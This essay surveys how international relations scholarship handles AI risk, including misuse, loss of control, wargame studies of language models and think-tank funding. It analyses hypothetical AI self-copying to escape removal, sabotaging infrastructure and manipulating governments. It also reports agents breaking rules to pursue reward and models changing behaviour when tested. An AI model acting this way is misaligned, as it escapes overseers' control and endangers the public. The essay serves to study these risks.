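Suppose the power fails across the northeastern United States in January, and investigators find that the attacker used AI to break into the grid's control systems. The same malicious code could have done the same damage in two different scenarios. A foreign government may have ordered the attack, hoping to delay American forces during a crisis over Taiwan. Or a misaligned AI system that had copied itself onto rented servers abroad may have cut the power, without orders from anyone, to slow down the engineers who were trying to remove it.

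| Standard question | If a government ordered the attack | If a misaligned system began it |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is responsible?** | A government, which spies may be able to identify from its communications and earlier operations | Perhaps nobody who intended it; the evidence leads to whoever rents out the servers |
| **What does the attacker want?** | Probably something connected with the crisis | Something its own developer may not know |
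| **How can we deter the next attack?** | By threatening retaliation or sanctions | There may be nothing to threaten that the system values |
| **When is it over?** | When the two governments reach a settlement | When someone has found and stopped every copy |

The standard questions can lead investigators to blame the wrong party for an attack by the misaligned system. If the servers are in China and China has a motive, investigators may well conclude that the Chinese government was responsible. The United States would then retaliate against a country that had attacked nobody and whose help it needed to shut the system down.

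The standard analysis also leaves out important questions. Are American hospitals and power companies running other copies of the same model, and would those copies behave the same way? Did the developer see warning signs in testing? Can the victims switch off the copies they rely on without causing a second blackout? Does the Chinese government also use the model, and so face the same danger?

Some of the work is the same whatever the attacker's motive, since utilities have to restore power and fix the vulnerability the attacker used. The two versions can also overlap. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who suggested in 2016 that an escaping AI could send its code to foreign governments "with the promise of helping them attain world domination". A government that accepted might think it was using the AI as a weapon without realizing that the AI was manipulating it.

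### What the reviews find

Sticher notes in *War and peace in the age of AI* that most research on AI and international security focuses on the military. Bode (2024), in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, finds that IR scholars have written about AI for longer than one might expect, and that their work centers on the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics, but not loss of control. The ethics literature she cites is largely about autonomous weapons, and the disinformation literature is largely about how governments such as Russia's use fake content.

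Bode also notes newer research that rethinks what technology is, questions the idea of an AI arms race, and looks more closely at which actors matter. Judging by Bode's references, these actors are mostly companies and outside experts. One study is about Google's machine-learning platform and the military. States are less central in this research, but the intent still comes from people.

The forum of linked essays by Baele and colleagues gives a similar picture. Baele and Bukhari begin its introduction, *Charting AI IR*, with a survey of 480 AI researchers, more than a third of whom thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. They then sort the IR literature into work on war, laws and norms, and strategy, and conclude that AI seems to accentuate existing rivalries more than it upsets the international system. Misaligned AGI appears in one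 sentence near the end, where the Brazilian diplomat Eugenio Garcia says countries may eventually need to coordinate in case someone builds it.

Baele's own essay in the forum is about deepfakes. He describes a simulation in which a rogue group used fake evidence to bring the United States and China to the brink of war. The scenario combines misuse and interstate war, the two dangers the field ranks highest. Kenneth Payne of King's College London comes closer to treating AI as an actor. He used to think AI would be good at tactics but poor at strategy, because strategy depends on understanding other minds, but language models made him doubt this within a year. Even so, his essay treats AI mainly as an adviser to human strategists.

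Also in the forum, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen argue that scholars of AI should study institutions and social conflicts more than the technology. They recall that early scholars of cyber conflict reasoned from the technical features of computer networks. Few of those scholars foresaw the main development of the 2010s, online propaganda campaigns, which depended on how societies had come to use the internet. This is a sensible lesson from technologies that do nothing until someone uses them. But when an AI system plans an attack itself, its technical details are also facts about the attacker, so scholars need to study them.

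### Fearon's ranking

Fearon is the most useful example because he ranks his concerns and explains the ranking. He doubts that AGI will produce decisive weapons or shift the balance of power enough to justify racing. His main worries are that it will give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction and help them with what he calls mass subversion.

Fearon thinks that if AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would obviously try. Even if only one in 100 million were willing, that would be 80 people. He is slightly less worried about governments, because they can deter one another and sign agreements, and they have to avoid infecting their own populations. Since most biological agents are hard to manufacture and spread, the worst case would be AI that made it easy to design one that spreads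 by itself.

He uses "mass subversion" to mean influence campaigns that make people distrust one another and their institutions. He thinks it fanciful that an AI could get huge majorities to believe whatever "it or its master" wanted. He finds it likelier that suspicion and division will grow, which he notes is already happening without much help from AI. This would make any large collective effort harder, including efforts to deal with AI.

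Fearon puts individuals and small groups ahead of governments, so this ranking isn't especially state-centric. But it does rely on the tool framing, as his use of the word "escape" shows. AI safety researchers use the word for a system that gets out of its developers' control, whereas Fearon uses it for unregulated access that allows people to come up with malicious uses, which places the danger in whoever gets hold of the AI.

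He admits that he has no "considered views" on AI systems with their own agency, which is more honest than confidently dismissing the danger. His ranking therefore covers only four of Mitre and Predd's five problems, and a reader who takes it as a ranking of all five will wrongly conclude that he considers the fifth a small danger, when he hasn't assessed it.

### The case for putting misuse first

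Analysts can use past cases of deliberate harm to estimate how often people attempt it and why they fail. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people, and Russia interfered in the American presidential election of 2016. Analysts have far fewer cases of AI systems causing serious harm that nobody intended.

There is now at least one case to study, however. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation* (2026), which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence that AI systems pursuing reward knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Pursuing reward is very different from trying to seize power, but an analyst looking for a hostile government or criminal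 behind the attack would not have found one.

A second advantage of starting with misuse is that analysts don't need a theory of what goals AI systems have. It is easy to understand why a terrorist might want a pathogen, but to predict what a misaligned system would do, an analyst has to take a position on what goals training produces, which AI researchers dispute. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

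Governments also know what to do about misuse. They can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders, and watch for people buying suspicious equipment. Fearon hopes that the United States and China will find a common interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists, as the superpowers did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He admits this would be harder with biology, where wide access to research probably has enormous benefits and inspectors would find it very hard to spot forbidden work.

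Suppose, for illustration, that each year misuse has a 10 percent chance of killing 10,000 people and loss of control has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a billion. Misuse would then kill an average of 1,000 people a year, and loss of control 100,000, a hundred times as many. A government program that prevented half of the misuse would save an average of 500 lives a year. A program of the same cost against loss of control would save more only if it removed more than 0.5 percent of that risk.

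The record is therefore a weak reason for putting misuse first, because it provides little evidence about very rare disasters. Rendall and colleagues make this point about nuclear weapons, arguing that governments have avoided nuclear war so far and now behave as if deterrence will work forever. The argument that governments know how to prevent misuse is much better, but it holds only as long as nobody knows how to reduce the risk of losing control. Studying that risk is one way to learn how to reduce it.

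Some measures help prevent both misuse and loss of control. A company that protects its models from thieves also makes it harder for a model to copy itself outside the company's systems. But a company could keep its models away from terrorists and still lose control of a model itself.

### Treating AI as an actor

IR scholars are used to analyzing actors that aren't people. They write that France fears something or China wants something, although a state has no brain. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, distinguishes flesh-and-blood, institutional and synthetic agents, and argues that AI disrupts the discipline's usual ideas about agency, which were already underdeveloped. AI doesn't have to be conscious to count as an actor in this sense. Rendall and colleagues point out that developers train systems to pursue complex strategies whether or not the systems experience anything.

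In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Burton (2024) thinks the field already has many of the theories it needs. His first example is the security dilemma, which he applies to states developing military AI. A few writers have applied it and other IR theories to the AI itself.

Neorealists argue that even a state with modest aims needs power. Similarly, an AI with almost any goal will do better if it has more resources and nobody shuts it down. So although AI has no inborn drive to survive and reproduce, as Payne observes, it may still have reason to protect itself, because survival is useful for most other purposes. Competition may also select for power-seeking. Rendall and colleagues expect the most powerful AI to come from states that want more international influence, and states that don't prioritize power to lose ground to those that do.

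But neorealists assume anarchy, and a new AI system starts out under developers who can test it, retrain it or switch it off. It would be in a position similar to a state's only after it had escaped their control. Nobody can design what a state wants, but developers may be able to train a system to have limited aims and accept being shut down.

Jervis's work on the security dilemma asks whether states can tell defense from offense. People would struggle to do this with AI, because a system that copies itself to other servers only to survive a shutdown looks just like one that is preparing to take over. Reassuring the AI would also require a major sacrifice, since the most convincing thing people could offer is to give up the ability to switch it off. The comparison fails if the AI's goals require resources that people need to live, because a security dilemma is a conflict between parties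 who could be content to leave each other alone.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) uses the bargaining model from Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war to analyze war between AI and humanity, the one problem Fearon leaves out of his ranking.

One cause of war in the model is disagreement about who would win. Suppose people and an AI dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both think they have a 50 percent chance of winning, war is worth 40 to each, and any deal that gives each at least 40 can keep the peace. If both think they have a 70 percent chance, war is worth 60 to each, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI, because people find AI capabilities hard to measure, can't reliably tell how an AI reasons, and have no past war of this kind to learn from.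 He also expects a severe commitment problem, because an AI that will be much stronger next year can't credibly promise to honor this year's deal.

Wars between states often stay limited because enemies recognize obvious stopping points, such as a river, a border or the other side's cities, which the strategist Thomas Schelling called focal points. An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would have little to spare in return for each other's restraint. Goldstein's proposals therefore include giving AI systems physical territory or citizenship in a democracy, measuring their capabilities better, and capping further increases.

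Goldstein thinks it makes sense to talk of war with AI systems that have no government, because they could organize through online polls and digital currencies and because most wars today are civil wars. The more serious problem, he acknowledges, is that the model is of little use if the AI is vastly stronger than people. If the AI had a 99.9 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and would lose only 0.01 by fighting, war would be worth 99.89 to it, and the best deal people could get would leave them 0.11. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, the online introduction to Goldstein's article, makes the same point about ants dealing with humans, writing that working out how to negotiate looks like "a small part of the ants' survival problem".

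Political scientists use **principal-agent theory** to study delegation. A principal, such as a government, relies on an agent, such as an army or a rebel group it sponsors. The agent has its own interests and knows more than the principal about what it is doing. The principal can choose its agents carefully, watch them, and penalize them for cheating. Suppose a contractor can save $10,000 by skipping a repair but would lose $100,000 in future business if an inspector noticed. Checking a little over one repair in ten is then enough to make cheating unprofitable.

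This theory suits AI systems that are still under human control better than neorealism does, but it depends on a penalty that the agent minds and can't escape. Nobody knows what an AI system would mind losing, and a system that could escape by cheating once could not be punished afterward. The inspector must also be able to recognize bad work, which may be impossible if the work is research that no person understands. Unlike other principals, developers can put the same agent through thousands of simulated temptations before giving it a real job. But Rendall and colleagues warn that leading systems can often recognize tests and sometimes change their behavior in response.

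In a 2024 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh analyze the control of superintelligence using republican constitutionalism, which holds that people are safe only if institutions divide and limit power. They write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". In the republican tradition, even a kind master is dangerous, because his subjects depend on his remaining kind. Republican thinkers could therefore object to a superintelligence without first deciding whether it was a tool or an actor. A government with an obedient superintelligence might rule over all other governments, and a superintelligence that escaped control might rule over that government too.

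Checks and balances work when the parties are roughly equal in strength. A court can restrain a president because enough officials, soldiers and voters will side with the court, but their support wouldn't be enough to restrain an AI that could outwit or replace all of them. A second superintelligence might be strong enough to restrain the first, but two copies of one model could easily have the same goals. These republican ideas are therefore most useful before anyone has built a superintelligence, while legislatures and courts can still limit how much power a company or government may give an AI.

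## How well security scholars understand AI systems

Security scholars need to know some technical facts about an AI system to tell whether deterrence or principal-agent theory applies to it. There are three kinds of these facts, and a scholar may know one kind well and another badly.

| | Example | Strategic questions that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **How developers train models** | Training adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well, and nobody writes the model's goals into it directly | Is AI a tool with no aims but its owner's? Can inspectors stop dangerous training by counting chips? |
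| **What current models can do** | A model can find software flaws or work alone for hours | Do attackers gain on defenders? How much is a six-month lead worth? |
| **How models fail** | A model can be wrong as fluently as it is right, and its copies share its weaknesses | Can officers rely on AI advice? How likely is a loss of control? |

Nobody seems to have tested how well security scholars understand AI systems. The nearest evidence comes from a pair of quiz questions about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that only 25 of about 9,000 adults in nine countries answered both correctly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that 33 of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did. Scholars who write about AI would presumably do better, but we can only guess how much better. The other evidence of their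 understanding is what they publish.

### Out of date on arrival

Zweibelson's February 2026 article on "strong AI" is better on training than on capabilities. He explains correctly that developers grow a model instead of building it part by part. Engineers therefore can't trace an AI system's bad decision to a faulty part, as a mechanic can with a car's failed brakes. On capabilities, he says the highest score on record on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, is 44.4 percent, by a version of Grok 4. Grok's developer had announced that score in July 2025, seven months before the article. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

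One article can't represent a field, but everyone who publishes on AI faces the same delay. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. A forum analysis of METR's earlier data, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, estimated that the length was growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It also expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which METR's November figure does not yet show.

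Horowitz and Kahn's study is an example of the lag. They ran their survey in 2022, posted a draft in June 2023 and published the article in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. Between survey and publication, the tasks models could complete would have become about nine times longer at the pace before 2024, or a hundred times longer at the pace of November 2026. Even METR has trouble keeping up. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so it had to develop longer ones.

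The publication delay most harms claims about what AI can't do, which may be false by the time they are published. Research on how people react to machines goes out of date more slowly. Kahn and colleagues justify comparing surveys from 2022 and 2025 partly by arguing that telling one aircraft from another has become no harder or easier. METR's numbers also come largely from software tasks, so they don't show that AI's usefulness in diplomacy or logistics has grown at the same rate.

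### Too narrow or too broad

Much of the academic literature still concerns AI that does one job, such as spotting tanks. A defense ministry can test such a program on pictures of tanks, and if it fails, the damage is mostly confined to targeting. If the ministry instead uses one general model for intelligence, logistics and planning, it learns little about those uses from a test on tanks, and a single flaw can affect all three at once. Scholars who study only single-task systems will underestimate both how useful general models are and how widely they can fail.

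Some scholars use one label for very different systems. Fearon openly applies "AGI" to everything from existing language models to superintelligence, and Zweibelson treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Most contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues had in mind a system that does a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as people, with some autonomy. This definition excludes many existing systems but doesn't require superintelligence.

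The broad label matters little for Fearon's nuclear argument, which is meant to hold even for a very capable AI. It is a bigger problem in arguments about loss of control. A developer can switch off an ordinary chatbot, but that is weak evidence that anyone could switch off a system able to copy itself and deceive its operators, and the difference is easy to miss when both have the same name. The label also makes AGI Calvinball easier to play, because either side can assume a stronger or weaker system partway through the argument.

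Zweibelson's version creates a different problem by assuming that the first AGI is already a superintelligence. That leaves no time for researchers to study human-level systems or for governments to respond to their failures. Total disruption then follows almost by definition, and any policy for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence looks pointless.

### Does knowing more about AI improve judgment?

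Horowitz and Kahn's experiment tests whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They practiced five times with feedback, then did ten more rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

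The researchers also scored each person's background in AI. Other things equal, people with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for people in the middle and fell to 16 percent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. But switching wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Also, only a fifth of the score came from the quiz. The rest came from familiarity and experience, so the pattern may reflect exposure to AI more than understanding of it.

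Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to the West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45 percent of trials.

AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in this second study. This doesn't fit well with the earlier curve, although the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a peak at middle levels of AI background. Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they also differed in nationality from most of the comparison group.

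Neither study tested scholars or senior officials. The experiment also used a narrow AI that named an aircraft and gave no reasons. A language model can defend a wrong answer at length, and Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often look plausible. People who know a little about AI could be even more likely to defer to such a system, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Language models in simulated crises

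Some scholars now study AI behavior directly by giving language models the role of a government. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from 2024, in which Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

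In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

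At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a time limit. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore be aggressive in another.

The 95 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds because the games were long, averaging about 16 turns, or roughly 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 percent of games would include at least one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum critique, also objects to how Payne simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, but never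 with a milder one. These accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and in both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme.

Payne reports where those two wars came from and says the scenarios are deliberately artificial. But the study had no human players, so it can't show that people would have been more careful in the same games. He suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training that rewards harmless answers, but acknowledges that he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. The simulation provides evidence about how models behave in one kind of test, but much weaker evidence about why they behave that way.

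Jensen and colleagues asked simpler questions many more times. Eight models chose from a fixed list of responses to 151 scenarios, which became 9,514 prompts when the researchers varied the country and the wording. Each model answered every prompt five times. In the crisis scenarios, models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, but no model chose to use them in more than 1.9 percent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), an experiment that Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

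Neither 95 percent nor 1.9 percent is a general rate at which AI uses nuclear weapons. A ministry that wants to know how a model would behave in its own headquarters would have to test that model with its own prompts and repeat the test after each update.

### Scholars, engineers and officials together

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is also a good example of collaboration, in this case between CSIS and the AI company Scale AI. Experts in international relations wrote the scenarios, and AI specialists checked the wording for anything that might push a model toward a particular answer. The team also shuffled the answer options each time, because models tend to favor certain positions in a list. A political scientist working alone could easily mistake that tendency for a preference for using force.

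Strategists and engineers notice different problems. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which the AI adversary behaved very rationally, and warns that such behavior can leave out a leader's psychology and what a regime needs to survive. An engineer might well have counted it as a success. The volume by Kreps and colleagues also brings both kinds of author together, but mostly in separate chapters, so Kreps and Brundage can disagree about the speed of AI progress without having to resolve their disagreement.

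In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 officials and other experts play the president's senior security advisers in a two-hour simulated crisis, with no preparation. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND researchers have run hundreds of these simulations.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND had run four times by October 2025, players first learn of a huge cyberattack that nobody can trace. A week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are still spreading, for unknown reasons. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought the government would need help from AI companies even to understand its attacker, and that by then it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively.

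In ten exercises, 119 participants played through the Viral Uplift scenario, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND's report on the exercises found that players' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI merely added to existing biological threats or transformed them. Which view is right depends on what AI can do, which strategists can't learn from the history of biological warfare alone.

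These exercises are good at revealing what officials would need to know. They can't show whether the scenario is realistic, because the designers decide in advance what the AI can do. They are also built to collect players' questions and ideas, not to measure whether players understand AI better afterward.

### What technical authors get wrong

Technical authors make mistakes about strategy too. The forum critic who found the problem with Payne's accidents also suggests that nuclear treaties might one day give outside AI systems a veto over human decisions to escalate. These systems could prevent a strike but not start one. If they could block retaliation, though, an enemy would have a strong reason to hack or deceive them, and perhaps to strike first once it thought it had succeeded.

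Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War has a similar weakness, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition. The analogy with mutual assured destruction in MAIM's name also has a similar weakness.

Technical authors may also overlook bureaucracy and assume that "the government" will detect a rogue system and shut it down. RAND's players pointed out that officials would have to rely on the owners of the affected networks to learn what the AI was doing, and that nobody had a plan for finding compromised systems and turning them off. Nobody has measured how common such errors are among technical authors either.

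### Errors that change the conclusion

Some of these errors hardly matter for catastrophic risk. Zweibelson's argument would be the same if he had cited a newer test score, since he already expects AI to surpass people soon. Horowitz and Kahn's curve would not change much if their experiment had used a more recent AI.

An error about the pace of progress is more serious. A government that expects AGI in 20 years can wait for better inspection devices before it negotiates a treaty, but one that expects AGI in two years has to start with the devices it has. Errors about training can matter even more. Someone who believes that an AI system will pursue only its owner's goals will not count loss of control as a danger, however closely they follow new models. The worst technical error is probably to assume that the first country with superintelligence could safely disarm its nuclear rivals, because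 that makes cutting corners on safety look worthwhile.

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, players with the same intelligence about China disagreed about policy, partly because they differed on a technical question, whether people could control the AI that the two countries were building. Players learn that China is spending $200 billion to reach AGI within a year, and then that an American company says it has already done so and wants government support. Predd and colleagues found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

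## Who pays for security research on AI, and does it matter?

In RAND's exercises, some players worried most about China and others about the AI itself. The organizations that pay for security research are divided in much the same way. Three Washington think tanks publish the names of their donors. CNAS lists them online, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists them in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and the Atlantic Council lists them in its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026). Kreps and colleagues name the donors to RAND's AGI initiative.

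| | Government | Technology companies and founders | Philanthropies worried about AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CNAS, October 2024 to September 2025** | The Pentagon's AI office, $500,000 or more | Amazon, $500,000 or more; Google and Meta, $100,000 to $249,999 each | Coefficient Giving, $500,000 or more |
| **CSET, 2025** | None listed | Google.org, $1 million or more; Eric Schmidt, $100,000 to $999,999 | Coefficient Giving not listed |
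| **Atlantic Council, 2025** | Defense and State Departments, $1 million or more each | Amazon Web Services, $500,000 to $999,999 | Coefficient Giving, $1 million or more |
| **RAND's AGI initiative, 2025** | None named, though RAND adds income from its own operations | None named | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Jaan Tallinn and others, amounts not given |

The foundation Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn helped found Skype, so the philanthropists worried about AI are often technology founders too. Money also moves between think tanks. CNAS received at least $250,000 from DALHAP Investments through RAND.

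### What officials ask for

Governments mostly influence research by buying it. *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022), a study of who funds nuclear policy research, reports that RAND received well over $250 million from the US government in 2018. An official who commissions a report usually has a decision to make, such as which weapons to buy or how to defend an ally. Few officials have a budget for finding out whether anyone could switch off a misaligned AI system, so few are likely to order a report on it.

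Officials can also influence research without paying for it. According to its *Funding Policy*, CSET bases its agenda partly on policymakers' questions. In 2025 its researchers reviewed nearly 3,000 Chinese defense contract awards to see how the Chinese military buys AI, and the chairman of the House China committee gave the keynote at a conference based partly on the results. CSET also held a closed-door workshop on AI that automates AI research. It describes that subject as central for AI insiders but "largely absent from policy conversations", which suggests that its staff can still choose topics officials haven't asked about.

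Researchers also move into government. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the White House in 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. He told the newspaper that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

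Even without pressure from donors, an analyst who wants a job like Buchanan's has a reason to write what officials find useful, and perhaps to avoid subjects they might consider science fiction.

### Companies and their founders

Technology companies and arms manufacturers both give to think tanks. Amazon and Northrop Grumman, for example, are both in CNAS's top group of donors. Donor lists show how much a company gave but not what it hoped to get, which could be anything from a favorable report to a seat at a dinner with generals.

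A founder's influence is easiest to see at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which former Google CEO Eric Schmidt started in October 2021. *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) gives SCSP's purpose as strengthening America's long-term competitiveness in AI and other technologies. SCSP is a private foundation under another Schmidt foundation and lists Schmidt as its chair. A tax filing on ProPublica lists SCSP's chief executive as an officer of a Schmidt foundation.

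Schmidt founded SCSP to study competition between countries, so he doesn't need to pressure its staff to do that. But a donor's interests can be broader than one organization's mission. Schmidt also helped write the MAIM proposal, which treats loss of control as one of the main reasons to stop a rival's superintelligence project.

AI companies now publish security research themselves. For a February 2026 OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and listed 12 technical uncertainties that AI developers could help resolve, including whether AI will make secrets harder to keep and how much computing power a country needs. None of the 12 is about whether people can keep control of the AI. Pruet and colleagues mostly leave that subject aside, noting that AI companies already give alignment a lot of attention.

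Pruet and colleagues also suggest that governments track "National Inference Compute", the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. OpenAI sells AI output and would benefit if governments came to see it as a measure of national power. But they also warn that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI, and they quote researchers who think AI might slow science down. The company's interests are more evident in its choice of questions than in its answers. Readers can at least allow for this, since OpenAI's name is on the paper.

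### The dispute over philanthropic money

Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had become RAND's chief executive and could decide how to spend both grants. He also joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested.

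POLITICO reported these grants in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It found that, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that this network would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms AI was already doing, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought that requiring licenses for advanced AI, which some in the network supported, would protect companies like OpenAI and Anthropic from competition.

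The organizations rejected the charge of undue influence:

- Open Philanthropy answered that many of its grantees don't share its concerns about catastrophe, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden the big companies more than small ones.
- RAND pointed to strict guidelines that stop funders from influencing its analysis.
- CSET maintained that it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations.
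- CNAS noted that it takes no institutional positions.
- Horizon denied screening fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks.

Horizon's denial is hard to assess. In a 2022 document about the fellowship, Open Philanthropy welcomed candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" but also promised ideological diversity.

A second POLITICO story, in December 2023, covered RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a POLITICO newsletter, described a wave of concern among RAND's staff. RAND's spokesman replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share what it learns, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

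In a 2024 letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Ted Cruz cited POLITICO's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts, and argued that the order contained all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony. RAND had described its role as providing initial recommendations. Cruz's letter is unreliable on the funding, since it wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. Even if he was right about the drafts, they show only that RAND influenced the government, and don't establish that donors influenced RAND.

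The episode in POLITICO's reporting that comes closest to a problem involves Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist. In April 2023, the month of the first RAND grant, he sent outside groups a plan for licensing advanced AI and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He labeled it "not a RAND report" and asked the groups to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan wasn't final. Alstott may well have held these views before the grant, but someone who reads only RAND's published reports, which list donors and undergo outside review, would miss this kind of influence.

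*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier 2026) continued the argument in the *Washington Examiner*, reporting on the money behind groups that warn about AI. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from the stake personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

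Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Money for checking on AI companies could therefore come to depend on those companies' share prices.

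### What nuclear researchers said about their donors

The best evidence on how donors affect security research comes from a study by Egeland and Pelopidas. They checked 45 leading foreign policy and defense think tanks for donations from companies that build or maintain nuclear weapon systems and from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. They report that every think tank had at least one such donor. By their percentages, however, 26 took money from the companies, 41 from the governments and 25 from both, so only 42 took money from either. The other three may be among the nine think tanks that belong to governments or have formal links to them.

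The finding is less dramatic than it sounds, because the list of governments includes every NATO member, Japan and Australia, so even a small grant from Denmark's foreign ministry would count. Many think tanks also don't publish exact amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much most of them depend on this money.

Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think-tank analysts and four people who managed grants for governments, a weapons company and a foundation. They found three kinds of influence.

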